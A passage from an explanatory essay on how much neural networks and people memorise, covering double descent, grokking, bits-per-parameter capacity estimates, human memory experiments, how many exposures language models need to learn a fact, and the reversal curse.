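As engineers enlarge a network, its error on new examples often falls, then rises, then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. The rise comes near the size at which the network can only just fit its training data, just as the five-parameter curve can pass through five points in exactly one way. Gwern quotes a 2019 summary by researchers at OpenAI, who found double descent in several kinds of network when they increased the size, the amount of data or the training time. They added that careful regularisation often removes it and that nobody fully understood why it happens.

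In a related effect called grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly while failing on new ones, then starts getting the new ones right much later in training. Researchers discovered it in small networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With seven numbers, 0 to 6, 3 ÷ 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which wraps around to 3. A network can store a table of such answers or learn a method for working them out.

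Storing a table of answers is usually quicker than learning a method that works for every question. But Gwern explains that large parameters make it easier to encode individual answers, so weight decay gradually erases the table. In grokking, then, the network memorises first, as step 2 predicts, but eventually settles on the general method, which can work with smaller parameters.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) studied how network size affects this. They trained small two-layer transformers, the type of network that language models use, on half of all possible questions in modular division and tested them on the other half. With 113 numbers on the clock, the training set has 6,328 questions. Each answer takes about 6.8 bits to specify, so the full set takes about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye also trained similar networks on random answers and found that these networks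 could store about 0.8 bits per parameter. A network would therefore need about 55,000 parameters to memorise all the training answers.

Networks somewhat above that size generalised straight away, although they had room for the table. Only considerably larger networks memorised first and generalised later.

Song and Ye explain this as a race. They timed how many epochs (complete passes over the data) a network needed to memorise random answers, and how many it needed to learn division. Memorising time depended almost entirely on f, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

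epochs to memorise ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 × f)

Memorising takes about 3,100 epochs if the data would fill half of the network, but only about 37 if it would fill a tenth. Learning the method also gets faster with size, but more gradually, as doubling the number of parameters cuts the time by a little more than half. Small networks therefore learn the method first, while large ones memorise the table first. Across ten clock sizes, the network size at which the two times were equal correlated almost perfectly with the size at which networks began to memorise first, although the latter was about a third smaller.

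This supports a modified version of step 2, in which spare capacity makes memorising faster relative to generalising. The large networks also found the rule, and in fewer epochs, so this doesn't show that surplus parameters stop a network from finding it. The setting is also about as favourable to generalisation as possible, because one exact rule answers every question, whereas most of what happens to a person in a day follows no rule.

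### How many bits can a language model memorise?

With ordinary text it is harder to tell memorising from generalising. A model that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" may have stored the answer or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by measuring how far a model can compress a text. A model that gives a text probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits, so a text that the model predicts well takes up little space. They then compare the model with a reference model, usually a larger one that has trained on much more data and so stands in for general knowledge of the language:

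bits memorised = length using the reference model − length using whichever model predicts the text better

If the reference model can compress a sentence to 60 bits and the tested model can compress it to 20, the tested model has memorised 40 bits about that sentence. If the reference model also compresses it to 20 bits, the tested model has memorised none, however well it completes the sentence.

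Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, and so contained 704 bits. As they added sequences, the number of bits a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

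These models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to GPT-3 means extrapolating by a factor of almost 10,000. The figure is also a lower bound, because training may not find the most compact way to store the data. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter. Song and Ye used the same general method and found 0.8 bits, so the result depends heavily on the network and its training.

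Tests on larger models provide some indirect support. Morris and colleagues derived a formula for how easily an outsider could tell, from a model's loss on a text, whether the text was in its training data. They tested the formula on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. When they made the largest model's training set nine times bigger, the outsider's score fell from 0.96 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The formula had predicted 0.95 and 0.55.

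Morris and colleagues also repeated the capacity experiment with web pages. Models with small training sets memorised nearly as much as their capacity allowed. Predictions on new text got worse as the amount of data approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the data exceeded it, which is double descent again. They suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to share information between texts, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

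This is the best evidence for step 2 in language models, and it seems to conflict with the small networks that could have stored the whole table of answers but learned division instead. The difference may lie in the data. A short rule can replace the whole division table, but no rule predicts the names, dates and odd phrasings on a web page, so a model with spare capacity can reduce its training loss on them only by storing them.

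### Is there room for the training text?

We can compare what a model could memorise with what it trained on by counting 3.6 bits per parameter and 4 bits per token of text. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model from 2024, is an extreme case that Morris and colleagues mention.

| Model | Capacity (bits) | Training text (bits) | Share it could memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10¹² | 53% |
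| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.8 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹³ | 0.05% |

GPT-3 could have held about half of its training text if it had stored nothing else. Step 4 is therefore right that GPT-3 lacked room for the whole corpus, but the claim is much stronger for newer models, which could hold a far smaller share of their training text. The DeepSeek figure is rough because Morris and colleagues measured small dense models, not a mixture of experts with 4-bit parameters.

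A model with a low parameter-to-data ratio can memorise only a small fraction of its data, but that fraction can still include many documents. At 5 bits per word, a 100,000-word novel contains about 500,000 bits, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro could in principle memorise more than 11 million novels. Gwern notes that models routinely memorise passages, sometimes whole pages, and memorise more as they grow.

Which passages a language model memorises probably depends heavily on repetition. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from their web text, gave the models the opening of each passage and checked whether they could continue it word for word. Models trained on tiny datasets could continue every passage. Models trained on large ones did no better on passages from their training data than on unseen ones, so their few successes came from generalisation. Real training data contains many duplicates,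 and a model has more chances to store a text that appears hundreds of times.

### How much do people remember?

The same comparison for people starts with their synapses, which could hold 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in total (10¹⁴ synapses at about 5 bits each). Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) show how to estimate the precision of a synapse in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They searched a reconstruction of tissue from a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, for places where one nerve fibre connects twice to the same branch of another cell. Both connections have had the same history of signals and should be equally strong, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

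Counting bits in this way gives only an upper limit. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that the limit applies to an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse directly, whereas a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons. Retrieval can be much less efficient. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses a model in which each synapse has only two strengths. In this model, when there are many synapses, the information stored grows only with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many synapses store ten times as much. A brain may partly avoid this by dividing its memories among many separate groups of synapses.

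In 1986, Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, estimated how much people actually retain. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so even a faint memory would help. He subtracted the score of people who had never seen the material to remove the effect of good guessing, then divided the remaining information by the study time to get the rate at which people retained information.

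The rate was about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over the waking hours of a 70-year life, this would total about 3 × 10⁹ bits, or 370 megabytes. Landauer's own estimate was around 10⁹ bits, which Merkle considers accurate to within a factor of ten.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a similar estimate for one kind of general knowledge. They asked how many bits are needed to pick out what an adult English speaker knows from everything a learner might have had to learn. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, or nearly 2,000 a day until age 18. Word meanings account for 12 million of these, the sounds of 40,000 words and idioms for another 400,000, and grammar for only about 700.

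The total depends mostly on the assumption that a word's meaning is a position in a 300-dimensional space, with one bit per dimension. Mollica and Piantadosi also made an estimate by assuming that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only need to match them to words, which still takes about 550,000 bits. Their upper estimate for what people know about their language is 40 million bits, only about 4% of the roughly 10⁹ bits of speech that a person hears by adulthood.

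#### Thousands of pictures at a glance

Experiments on picture memory are the strongest evidence that people store single exposures. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) showed five students 2,000 photographs a day for five days, for five seconds each. The students then saw 160 pairs of one old and one new photograph, and correctly picked the old one about 83% of the time. Because guessing would be right half the time, Standing counted each error as two forgotten pictures. On this basis, the students remembered about 6,600 of the 10,000.

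Two days after seeing 1,000 items of one kind, people remembered about 880 striking photographs, 770 ordinary ones or 615 words. The number remembered kept rising with the number shown, so Standing found no sign of an upper limit.

The students could have done well without remembering much about each picture, since the new photograph was usually quite different from the old one. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, made the test harder. They showed 14 people 2,500 objects for three seconds each. The participants did not know which details they would be tested on. Afterwards, they chose the correct object 92% of the time when the alternative was an unrelated object, 88% when it was another object of the same kind, and 87% when it was the same object in a different position or state.

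Standing's and Brady's results both support step 2, because they show that people retain particular things they have seen once. But the amount of information retained may be small. Using a method of Landauer's, Brady and colleagues calculated that people would need to store a random code of 17.8 bits for each object to make as few mistakes as they did, or about 44,500 bits for all 2,500 objects. That is 6 bits per second of viewing, not far from Landauer's estimate of two.

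The 17.8 bits are enough to tell each object from the others, just as the number on a library book identifies the book without indicating its length. Brady and colleagues stress that their method does not measure the visual information people stored, and that their results do not imply photographic memory. People may have stored far more than 17.8 bits about each object, or they may have relied on a few distinctive details. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* describes an experiment in which people recognised pictures of 400 doors with about 85% accuracy, which fell by 20% when the researchers removed the details around the doors.

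### Unused capacity

Landauer's estimate of 10⁹ bits is 1/500,000 of the 5 × 10¹⁴ bits that synapses might hold. Mollica and Piantadosi mention a lower estimate of 10¹³ bits for the cortex, but even that is 10,000 times Landauer's. To fill 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in 70 years, a person would have to store about 340,000 bits every waking second.

The estimate of what people remember is incomplete because it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. The title of Landauer's *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988) also makes clear that the estimate is not a limit on what the brain could hold. The estimate may also be too high, because people later forget much of what they can recognise after two days. But it would have to be too low by a factor of many thousands for recallable memories to fill a large part of the brain's apparent capacity.

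Much of that capacity may not be for storing memories, because synapses are also used for seeing, moving and thinking. A network with 3.5 million parameters could store 12.5 million bits at the rate Morris and colleagues measured, but nobody would expect it to hold a conversation. The brain may also keep many redundant copies of what it stores, which would fit with Gwern's observation that children can recover remarkably well after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain.

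If people remember about 10⁹ bits over a lifetime, a network with 300 million parameters would have room for all of it, and GPT-3 would have room for about 600 such lifetimes. GPT-3 is short of room only relative to its training text. So greater absolute capacity than GPT-3's cannot explain why people remember episodes, unless they remember far more than anyone has measured.

A defender of step 2 could reply that spare capacity is what matters, because new memories then do not have to compete with old ones. Song and Ye's results offer some support for this, since networks memorised faster when the data would fill less of their capacity. But the results also suggest a limit, because under the formula they fitted, even a network with unlimited spare capacity would need about 12 epochs to memorise its data. Spare capacity reduced the number of exposures needed from thousands to about a dozen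 but never to one, at least with the training settings they used. People remember a photograph after a single exposure, so the brain must have something besides spare synapses, perhaps much larger changes to the synapses that take part.

### Gwern's catapulting hypothesis

Gwern's hypothesis, which Gwern rates as "unlikely", also relies on very large changes, but here they prevent memorising. On this view, training moves an ordinary language model to the nearest solution that lowers its loss, a mixture of stored text and shortcuts that work on most examples. In the brain, large learning steps keep destroying stored details, because those details depend on precise parameter values. A general rule survives better because it is simpler and many different parameter settings produce it.

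Gwern calls this "catapulting", since a large step can throw the network out of a poor solution and towards a better one far away. The surplus parameters help by providing smooth routes between solutions. Training would alternate between large steps to explore new solutions and small steps to refine them. Performance would look bad for a long time, somewhat as children go through phases of confident mistakes before mastering something.

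The hypothesis would explain why people are so forgetful despite having so many synapses. Most people cannot recite a page they have just read. Gwern mentions studies in which people struggled to say how a printed "g" is formed or which way Lincoln faces on an American penny.

Picture memory is an obvious difficulty for the hypothesis, since people can memorise thousands of objects well enough to tell them apart after seeing each for three seconds. The hypothesis could still hold if recognising a picture needs only a few distinctive details and the brain discards the rest. Gwern's own discussion of research on spaced repetition, in which people review material at growing intervals, raises a harder problem. Better memorisation there seems to improve understanding, which is strange if memorising hinders abstraction. Gwern suggests that memorising a few well-chosen facts may help, while memorising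 masses of trivia gets in the way.

In the experiments on modular division, extra parameters tended to make networks memorise first, which is the opposite of what catapulting requires. Gwern expects this under ordinary training and argues that only heavy regularisation, mainly through large learning steps, would reverse it. The disagreement with step 2 is therefore more about how the brain learns than how many parameters it has.

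Gwern's full-scale test would train a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million carefully filtered words, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. Gwern guessed the size from the observation that networks that grok tend to be several orders of magnitude larger than seems necessary. He found essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on large language models trained with this kind of learning-rate schedule.

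A much cheaper test would use arithmetic, which language models up to GPT-4 got wrong in odd ways. Researchers would compare training methods on only the hardest 0.1% of problems, because a model that had memorised many common answers would do well on average. A catapulted model could be worse at first, but its error on the hard problems should fall faster with more training and eventually drop below the ordinary model's. Researchers could then check whether the network contains a correct method for arithmetic. Gwern also suggests training small image classifiers in this way and testing whether they resist adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to fool a network.

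A success in either small test would show that the training method works, but it would not show that brains use it.

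## Can a language model learn a fact from one exposure?

With suitable settings, a language model trained on a sentence once can tell it from an unseen one more reliably than people can. Step 4 of the memorisation argument, that a model must see something many times before gradient updates embed it, is therefore false as a limit on what one update can do. In ordinary pretraining, though, small models usually need tens or hundreds of exposures before they can state a fact when asked. Each exposure has only a small effect, and later updates undo much of it.

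### What one update does

Suppose a model has to complete the made-up sentence "The capital of Orvania is Tesk", and at first considers 100 words equally likely to come last. One parameter is the score for "Tesk", which starts at 0, and the other 99 words keep a score of 0:

probability of "Tesk" = e^score / (e^score + 99)

The probability starts at 0.01. The slope of the loss for this parameter is −(1 − probability), which is −0.99 at first. With a learning rate of 1, an update on this sentence alone raises the score to 0.99 and the probability to 0.026. Six such updates bring the probability to about 0.6.

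If the sentence is in a batch with 99 others that have nothing to do with Orvania, the average slope is a hundred times smaller, so one update raises the probability only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. The model then needs about 560 exposures to reach 0.5.

Real batches dilute a sentence far more. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a 20-token statement of a fact made up one part in 79,000 of a batch used to train a 360-million-parameter model.

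The simple average exaggerates the problem, however, because most language models train with a method called Adam, which rescales each step. Adam divides the step for each parameter by a running estimate of how large that parameter's slope usually is. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, use this to model the expected effect of one exposure:

change in a parameter = −learning rate × the fact's contribution to the slope ÷ usual size of the slope

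A larger batch shrinks the fact's contribution, but it also shrinks the usual slope, because random differences between examples partly cancel out. If those differences make up most of the slope, a batch 100 times larger reduces a single example's effect by a factor of about 10, at the same learning rate. One sentence among a million tokens therefore has more effect than its share of the batch suggests, though the effect is still very small.

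### What later updates undo

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learned and then forgot individual facts. They took partly trained copies of OLMo, an open model whose training text is public, and resumed pretraining with invented passages added to the batches, including one about a fictional government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 updates apart, either word for word or reworded each time.

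After each exposure, the model gave a clearly higher probability to phrases from the passage. The probability peaked several updates later, because the training method carries part of each step over into the next ones. It then fell as training continued on other text, quickly at first and more slowly later. Repeating a passage word for word raised the probability more than rewording it did, but the model forgot repeated passages faster, and after 2,000 updates the two methods had left similar gains.

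The rate of forgetting can decide whether a model ever learns a rare fact. In the Orvania example, suppose each exposure adds 0.5 to the score for "Tesk", and other updates erase 60% of the accumulated score before the next exposure. The score then approaches 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83, but never exceeds it, so the probability of "Tesk" stays at about 0.02 however often the sentence recurs. If other updates erase only 10%, the score approaches 5, and the probability passes 0.5 after 24 exposures. Chang and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for why language models learn so little about obscure subjects.

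They also found that models forgot more slowly when trained on batches of 2,048 sequences than on batches of 128. A large batch weakens each exposure, but the model also makes fewer updates for the same amount of text, so it has fewer chances to overwrite what it has stored.

### Recognition, recall and retention

Whether a model has "learned" a sentence depends on the test. Recognition means telling the sentence apart from one the model has not seen. Recall means completing the sentence from its beginning. Retention means still passing either test after training on other text.

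*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) measured all three in 19 pretrained models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. Orhan trained the models on 600 sentences from blog posts published too recently to be in their pretraining data, and counted a sentence as recognised if the model had a lower loss on it than on a new sentence. He based the design on a 1967 experiment on human memory by the psychologist Roger Shepard.

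After one exposure, nearly all the models recognised the sentences with very high accuracy, and every model beat Shepard's estimate for people. Shepard's sentences were shorter and simpler, so people probably had the easier task. The models still did well when they had to tell the original sentence from a paraphrase, or from a copy with one word changed to a synonym. For instance, they could tell "no obligation to give to you" from "no duty to give to you".

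Recall took more exposures. After one, no model came close to completing all the sentences correctly. After two, the best models, usually the larger ones, did very well, and after three most models were nearly perfect. Three exposures is fewer than the dozen or so epochs that Song and Ye's formula gives as the minimum for small networks memorising random answers, so their figure is not a general limit on learning by gradient updates.

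Orhan tested retention in a model with 6 billion parameters that had read each sentence three times. As the model then trained on news text, its recall dropped steeply within about ten updates and declined slowly after that. Even after 100,000 updates, its recall of ordinary sentences was above chance, and it could complete a few of them almost perfectly. Its recall of random words or characters fell to chance after about ten updates. The model retained recognition much better than recall. Orhan points out that human memory also tends to decline quickly at first and then slowly, with some memories lasting for decades.

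These results refute the strong reading of step 4, since one exposure did leave a usable trace in the parameters. The comparison with people is less impressive. A computer can compare two losses to many decimal places, so a very slight change is enough for recognition, whereas a person has to judge whether a sentence feels familiar. Orhan also searched for the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory, so the scores show what gradient updates can do when storing sentences is the only goal.

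In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted how many passes each model needed before its top prediction was correct for 90% of the tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes, even at the same learning rate.

Tirumala and colleagues also inserted a special batch of text once during training. The share of its tokens that a model predicted correctly fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher value in larger models. The researchers concluded that larger models forget less. But their measure includes words that any good model could guess from the context. Larger models guess better on text they have never seen, so some of the difference is probably due to general skill rather than memory. In the smallest model, showing the batch several times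 before resuming ordinary training raised the final level by only about one percentage point, and spacing out the repetitions had even less effect.

### How many exposures does pretraining take?

In two experiments from 2026, researchers mixed invented facts into pretraining text and controlled how often each fact appeared. Lu and Zhang wrote biographies of 20,000 imaginary people, each with details such as a birth city, a university and an employer. They added these to web text, for a total of a billion tokens. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times, always in sentences built from a few templates. After training, they gave the model the start of one of these sentences and checked whether it supplied the right detail.

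The model, which had about 42 million parameters, rarely learned a fact from eight or fewer exposures. Its recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from about 10 to 100.

The number of exposures needed also depended on arithmetic precision. When Lu and Zhang used 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for most of the multiplications, the model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although its loss on ordinary web text was only about 2% higher. Lower precision adds noise to the slopes, and under Adam this noise reduces how much the model learns from each exposure. Two models of the same size can therefore differ considerably in how fast they learn rare facts while having almost the same average loss.

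Gaber and colleagues used 2,048 invented facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". They stated each fact in many different short texts and then tested the model with four-choice questions it had not seen in training. Accuracy started at about 34%, rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at about 96% near 1,000. The run had 4,600 updates, so a fact seen 1,000 times appeared in roughly every fifth batch.

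Gaber and colleagues used batches with 48 times as many tokens as Lu and Zhang's, which may be one reason their model needed more exposures. But they also worded their facts in more varied ways and used a different test, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of batch size.

#### Facts in Wikipedia

Exposures to a real fact are harder to count, because a text can express the same fact in many ways. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Uganda and Kampala. They then had each model rank versions of a statement with different answers filled in. Accuracy was 26–33% on facts whose two halves appeared together in fewer than 1,024 sentences and 79–89% on the rest.

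They summarised the relation between encounters and accuracy with a formula:

probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + encounters)^α

A higher α means a model learns more from each encounter. The best model had an α of 0.12, which gives a 12% chance of a correct answer with no encounters, 19% with one, 34% with ten and 49% with a hundred. On this estimate, a single encounter has a real but small effect. The formula is less reliable for very common facts. It predicts 62% accuracy for the best model at a thousand encounters, while the measured accuracy above 1,024 was 85%. The counts are also rough, since a sentence can contain both "Uganda" and "Kampala" without the fact that Kampala is the capital of Uganda.

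Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, counted mentions more carefully by labelling the people, places and things in Wikipedia, even in many passages that call them only "he" or "the team". They trained models of up to a billion parameters on the labelled text, then tested them on questions where the models had to produce the answer themselves. The models got about 7% of all questions right, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together.

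The largest model was tested every 20,000 updates. Over the course of training, it learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared in only 1 to 10 passages between tests, and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. Among the most frequent facts, those it got right had more often appeared with both names spelled out, so a model may learn very little from some of the encounters that researchers count.

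| Study | Parameters | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orhan | 125 million to 13 billion | Tell a studied sentence from a new one | Very high accuracy after 1 exposure |
| Orhan | 125 million to 13 billion | Complete a studied sentence | Nearly perfect after about 3 exposures |
| Lu and Zhang | 42 million | Supply a detail from a biography | 20% to 80% recall between about 10 and 100 exposures |
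| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million | Answer a four-choice question | Accuracy levels off near 1,000 exposures |
| Christoph and colleagues | 172 to 432 million | Rank possible answers | 79–89% accuracy above 1,024 encounters |

### Why fine-tuning needs so few exposures

Orhan's method is a form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of text. The figures of 3 and 1,000 exposures come from very different conditions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

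Each sentence has a much larger share of the update in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Even if Orhan had put all 600 sentences into one batch, each would have made up 1/600 of it, compared with 1/79,000 for a fact in Gaber and colleagues' pretraining.

The time between study and test is also much shorter than in pretraining. Orhan tested recall as soon as the model had finished reading the 600 sentences. In pretraining, a fact's last exposure may come hundreds or thousands of updates before the test, and Orhan's retention results show that a model can lose much of its recall in ten updates.

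A third difference is the test. Completing a sentence in its original wording is easier than answering a new question about it, so three exposures might not have been enough for Gaber and colleagues' questions. The models in the controlled pretraining studies were also small, but size cannot explain the whole gap, because Orhan's smallest models had only about a third as many parameters as Gaber and colleagues' model.

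There is only weak evidence that prior knowledge makes a fully trained model learn faster. Chang and colleagues injected their passages into copies of OLMo that had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and the gain from each exposure was no larger in the later copies. Orhan repeated the experiments with a model that had trained on only 143 million tokens, and it did about as well as the fully trained one. Both studies measured changes in the probability of particular phrases or sentences, so prior knowledge could still help a model in other ways, such as working out what a new fact implies.

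The settings that let fine-tuning store sentences so quickly would not suit pretraining, because large steps disturb other knowledge. When Orhan trained models on strings of random words, a single exposure was enough for them to assign such strings a higher probability than ordinary sentences. The update raised the probability of the random strings but also lowered that of normal English. This may matter little in a short experiment, especially if the damage is easy to repair. In pretraining, where trillions of tokens update the same parameters, large steps would keep erasing what earlier steps had stored.

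### Why larger models keep rare things

According to step 5 of the argument, a larger model should need fewer exposures, and several of these studies support this. Chang and colleagues found that an exposure had a greater effect on the version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters than on the one with 1 billion. In Christoph and colleagues' study, larger models did 2 to 4 percentage points better on rare facts than smaller models of the same design, but were not consistently better on common facts.

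Two of their models used the Llama design, with 208 million and 360 million parameters and α values of 0.103 and 0.120. Their formula suggests that the smaller one would need roughly 15 encounters with a fact to match what the larger one learned from 10, and roughly 215 to match what it learned from 100. The other three designs give similar ratios. This is a large reduction in encounters for a model only 1.7 times the size, though each figure comes from a single training run. Design also mattered, as the smaller Llama model did slightly better on rare facts than a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters.

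Gottesman and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones. Part of the conflict comes from labelling, because Christoph and colleagues' "rare" group includes facts with several hundred encounters. But they also found that larger models did better on facts with 128 encounters or fewer. The rest of the conflict may come from the tests, because a model that has learned a fact only weakly can rank the right answer first among a few options yet fail to produce it when no options are given.

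#### Competition between common and rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain why size should help particularly with rare things. In their simplified theory, a model has room for a limited number of features, or patterns it can use to make predictions. Training favours the features that lower the total loss most. How much a feature lowers it depends on how often its task appears, multiplied by how much the feature helps on that task.

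Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%. In each task, the first feature is worth 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. After multiplying by frequency, the common task's features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature is worth 0.05. A model with room for four features uses all four for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, even with unlimited data. A model with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature.

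This causes small models to repeatedly learn and forget the rare task. An example of the rare task moves the parameters in a useful direction, but updates from the common task move them back before the next rare example arrives. A larger model has already learned nearly everything useful about the common task, so updates from that task are weak and don't erase what the model learned from the rare one.

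Huang and colleagues tested this in small networks by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 updates and then showing many examples of it at once, to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks lost almost all of what they had learned about the task between showings, while wide networks retained enough for later showings to add to it.

They then pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and injected two invented tasks, comparing symbols in a hidden order and adding numbers that wrap around. The larger models learned these tasks when examples appeared much less often in training, and could also solve examples they had not seen. To measure interference, Huang and colleagues compared the direction of updates from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.10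 in the 20-million-parameter model, though it varied widely between batches, and was almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

This is good evidence that size improves retention, but not that one exposure is enough. Even the rarest injected task appeared about once every ten batches, or about 5,000 examples in a run of 50,000 updates. Both tasks also followed rules, so each example helped the model learn the others, which wouldn't happen with an isolated fact.

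Their account suggests a better version of step 4, in which a shortage of room can make a model slow to learn a fact because the rest of its training text keeps displacing the fact. At the rate Morris and colleagues measured, Gaber and colleagues' model could store about 1.3 billion bits. The 2,048 short facts would take up a tiny part of that, so their size doesn't explain why the model needed hundreds of exposures. But its 7.2 billion tokens of training text contained roughly 29 billion bits, far more than the model's parameters could store.

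### Storing, keeping or retrieving?

Models with as few as 125 million parameters stored a trace of a single example after one exposure, so storing a trace is not the main obstacle. Ordinary pretraining lacks a way to strengthen the trace without damaging everything else, and then to protect it from later updates. Orhan reached a similar conclusion and named retention as the key problem. Later evidence supports this for rare facts in models of up to a few billion parameters.

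In the largest models, retrieval seems to matter more. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and separated facts that a model had not stored from facts it had stored but could not produce. The leading models had stored nearly all the facts in the test, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could write out their reasoning before answering, the failure rate fell to 11–12%. More than 70% of the errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were failures to recall a stored fact.

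Calderon and colleagues also found that increasing a model's size improved storage more than recall, so retrieval failures made up a larger share of larger models' errors. They did not control how often the models were trained on each fact, and a leading model may have been trained on most of them many times. We therefore cannot tell from their results whether such a model would retain a fact after one exposure.

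No study here directly tests whether a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can learn a fact from one exposure. Among the sizes tested, larger models learn more from each exposure and forget less of it afterwards, and step 5 depends on this trend. But if the pattern that Calderon and colleagues found continues, a much larger model might store almost everything after reading it once and still be unable to produce much of it when asked.

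## Why can a model recite a fact that it cannot use?

Training a language model on a sentence teaches it to continue that sentence, but does not reliably teach it what the sentence implies, even if the model has ample spare capacity and is trained on the sentence more than a thousand times. A learner can therefore memorise single examples and still learn very little from each one, so the ability to memorise cannot by itself explain why people learn from so little data.

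### One fact and three questions

Suppose a model trains on "The capital of Orvania is Tesk" until it completes the sentence correctly, and separately learns that the river Luma flows through Tesk. The table shows how we expect the model to answer without writing out any reasoning, based on experiments with similar invented facts. The last column is for a model that never trained on the two sentences but has both in its prompt.

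| Question | After training on the sentences | With the sentences in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Orvania? | Usually right | Right |
| Tesk is the capital of which country? | Almost always wrong | Almost always right |
| Which river flows through the capital of Orvania? | No better than guessing | Better than guessing |

The failure in the second row is known as the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. When the training sentences put the description first, GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1% of names. When the sentences put the name first, GPT-3 was given a description and assigned the right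 name no higher probability than a random one.

Every version of GPT-3 got at least 96% of the reversed questions right when the prompt included the statement and three solved examples. Versions with 350 million to 175 billion parameters all failed when they were trained on the statement instead, so a 500-fold increase in size made no visible difference.

Common facts often appear in both orders in ordinary text, which partly hides the problem. Even so, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but the celebrity when given the parent in only 33%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that even training on trillions of tokens does not remove the problem, because so many facts are rare.

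People also find it harder to recall things backwards, for example when reciting the alphabet. But Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people fail as completely as the models did.

### Why an update works in one direction

When the model trains on "The capital of Orvania is Tesk", the update raises the score for "Tesk" after "The capital of Orvania is". The reversed question depends on the score for "Orvania" after "Tesk is the capital of", which does not affect the loss on the training sentence. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" for this reason.

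*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a very small transformer. A network trained on facts in one direction gives all the candidate answers to a reversed question the same score. The paper also proves that adding sentences that contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data gives the right answer the highest score.

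A simplified table of scores shows why this could work:

| Name in the question | Score for "Alice" | Score for "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

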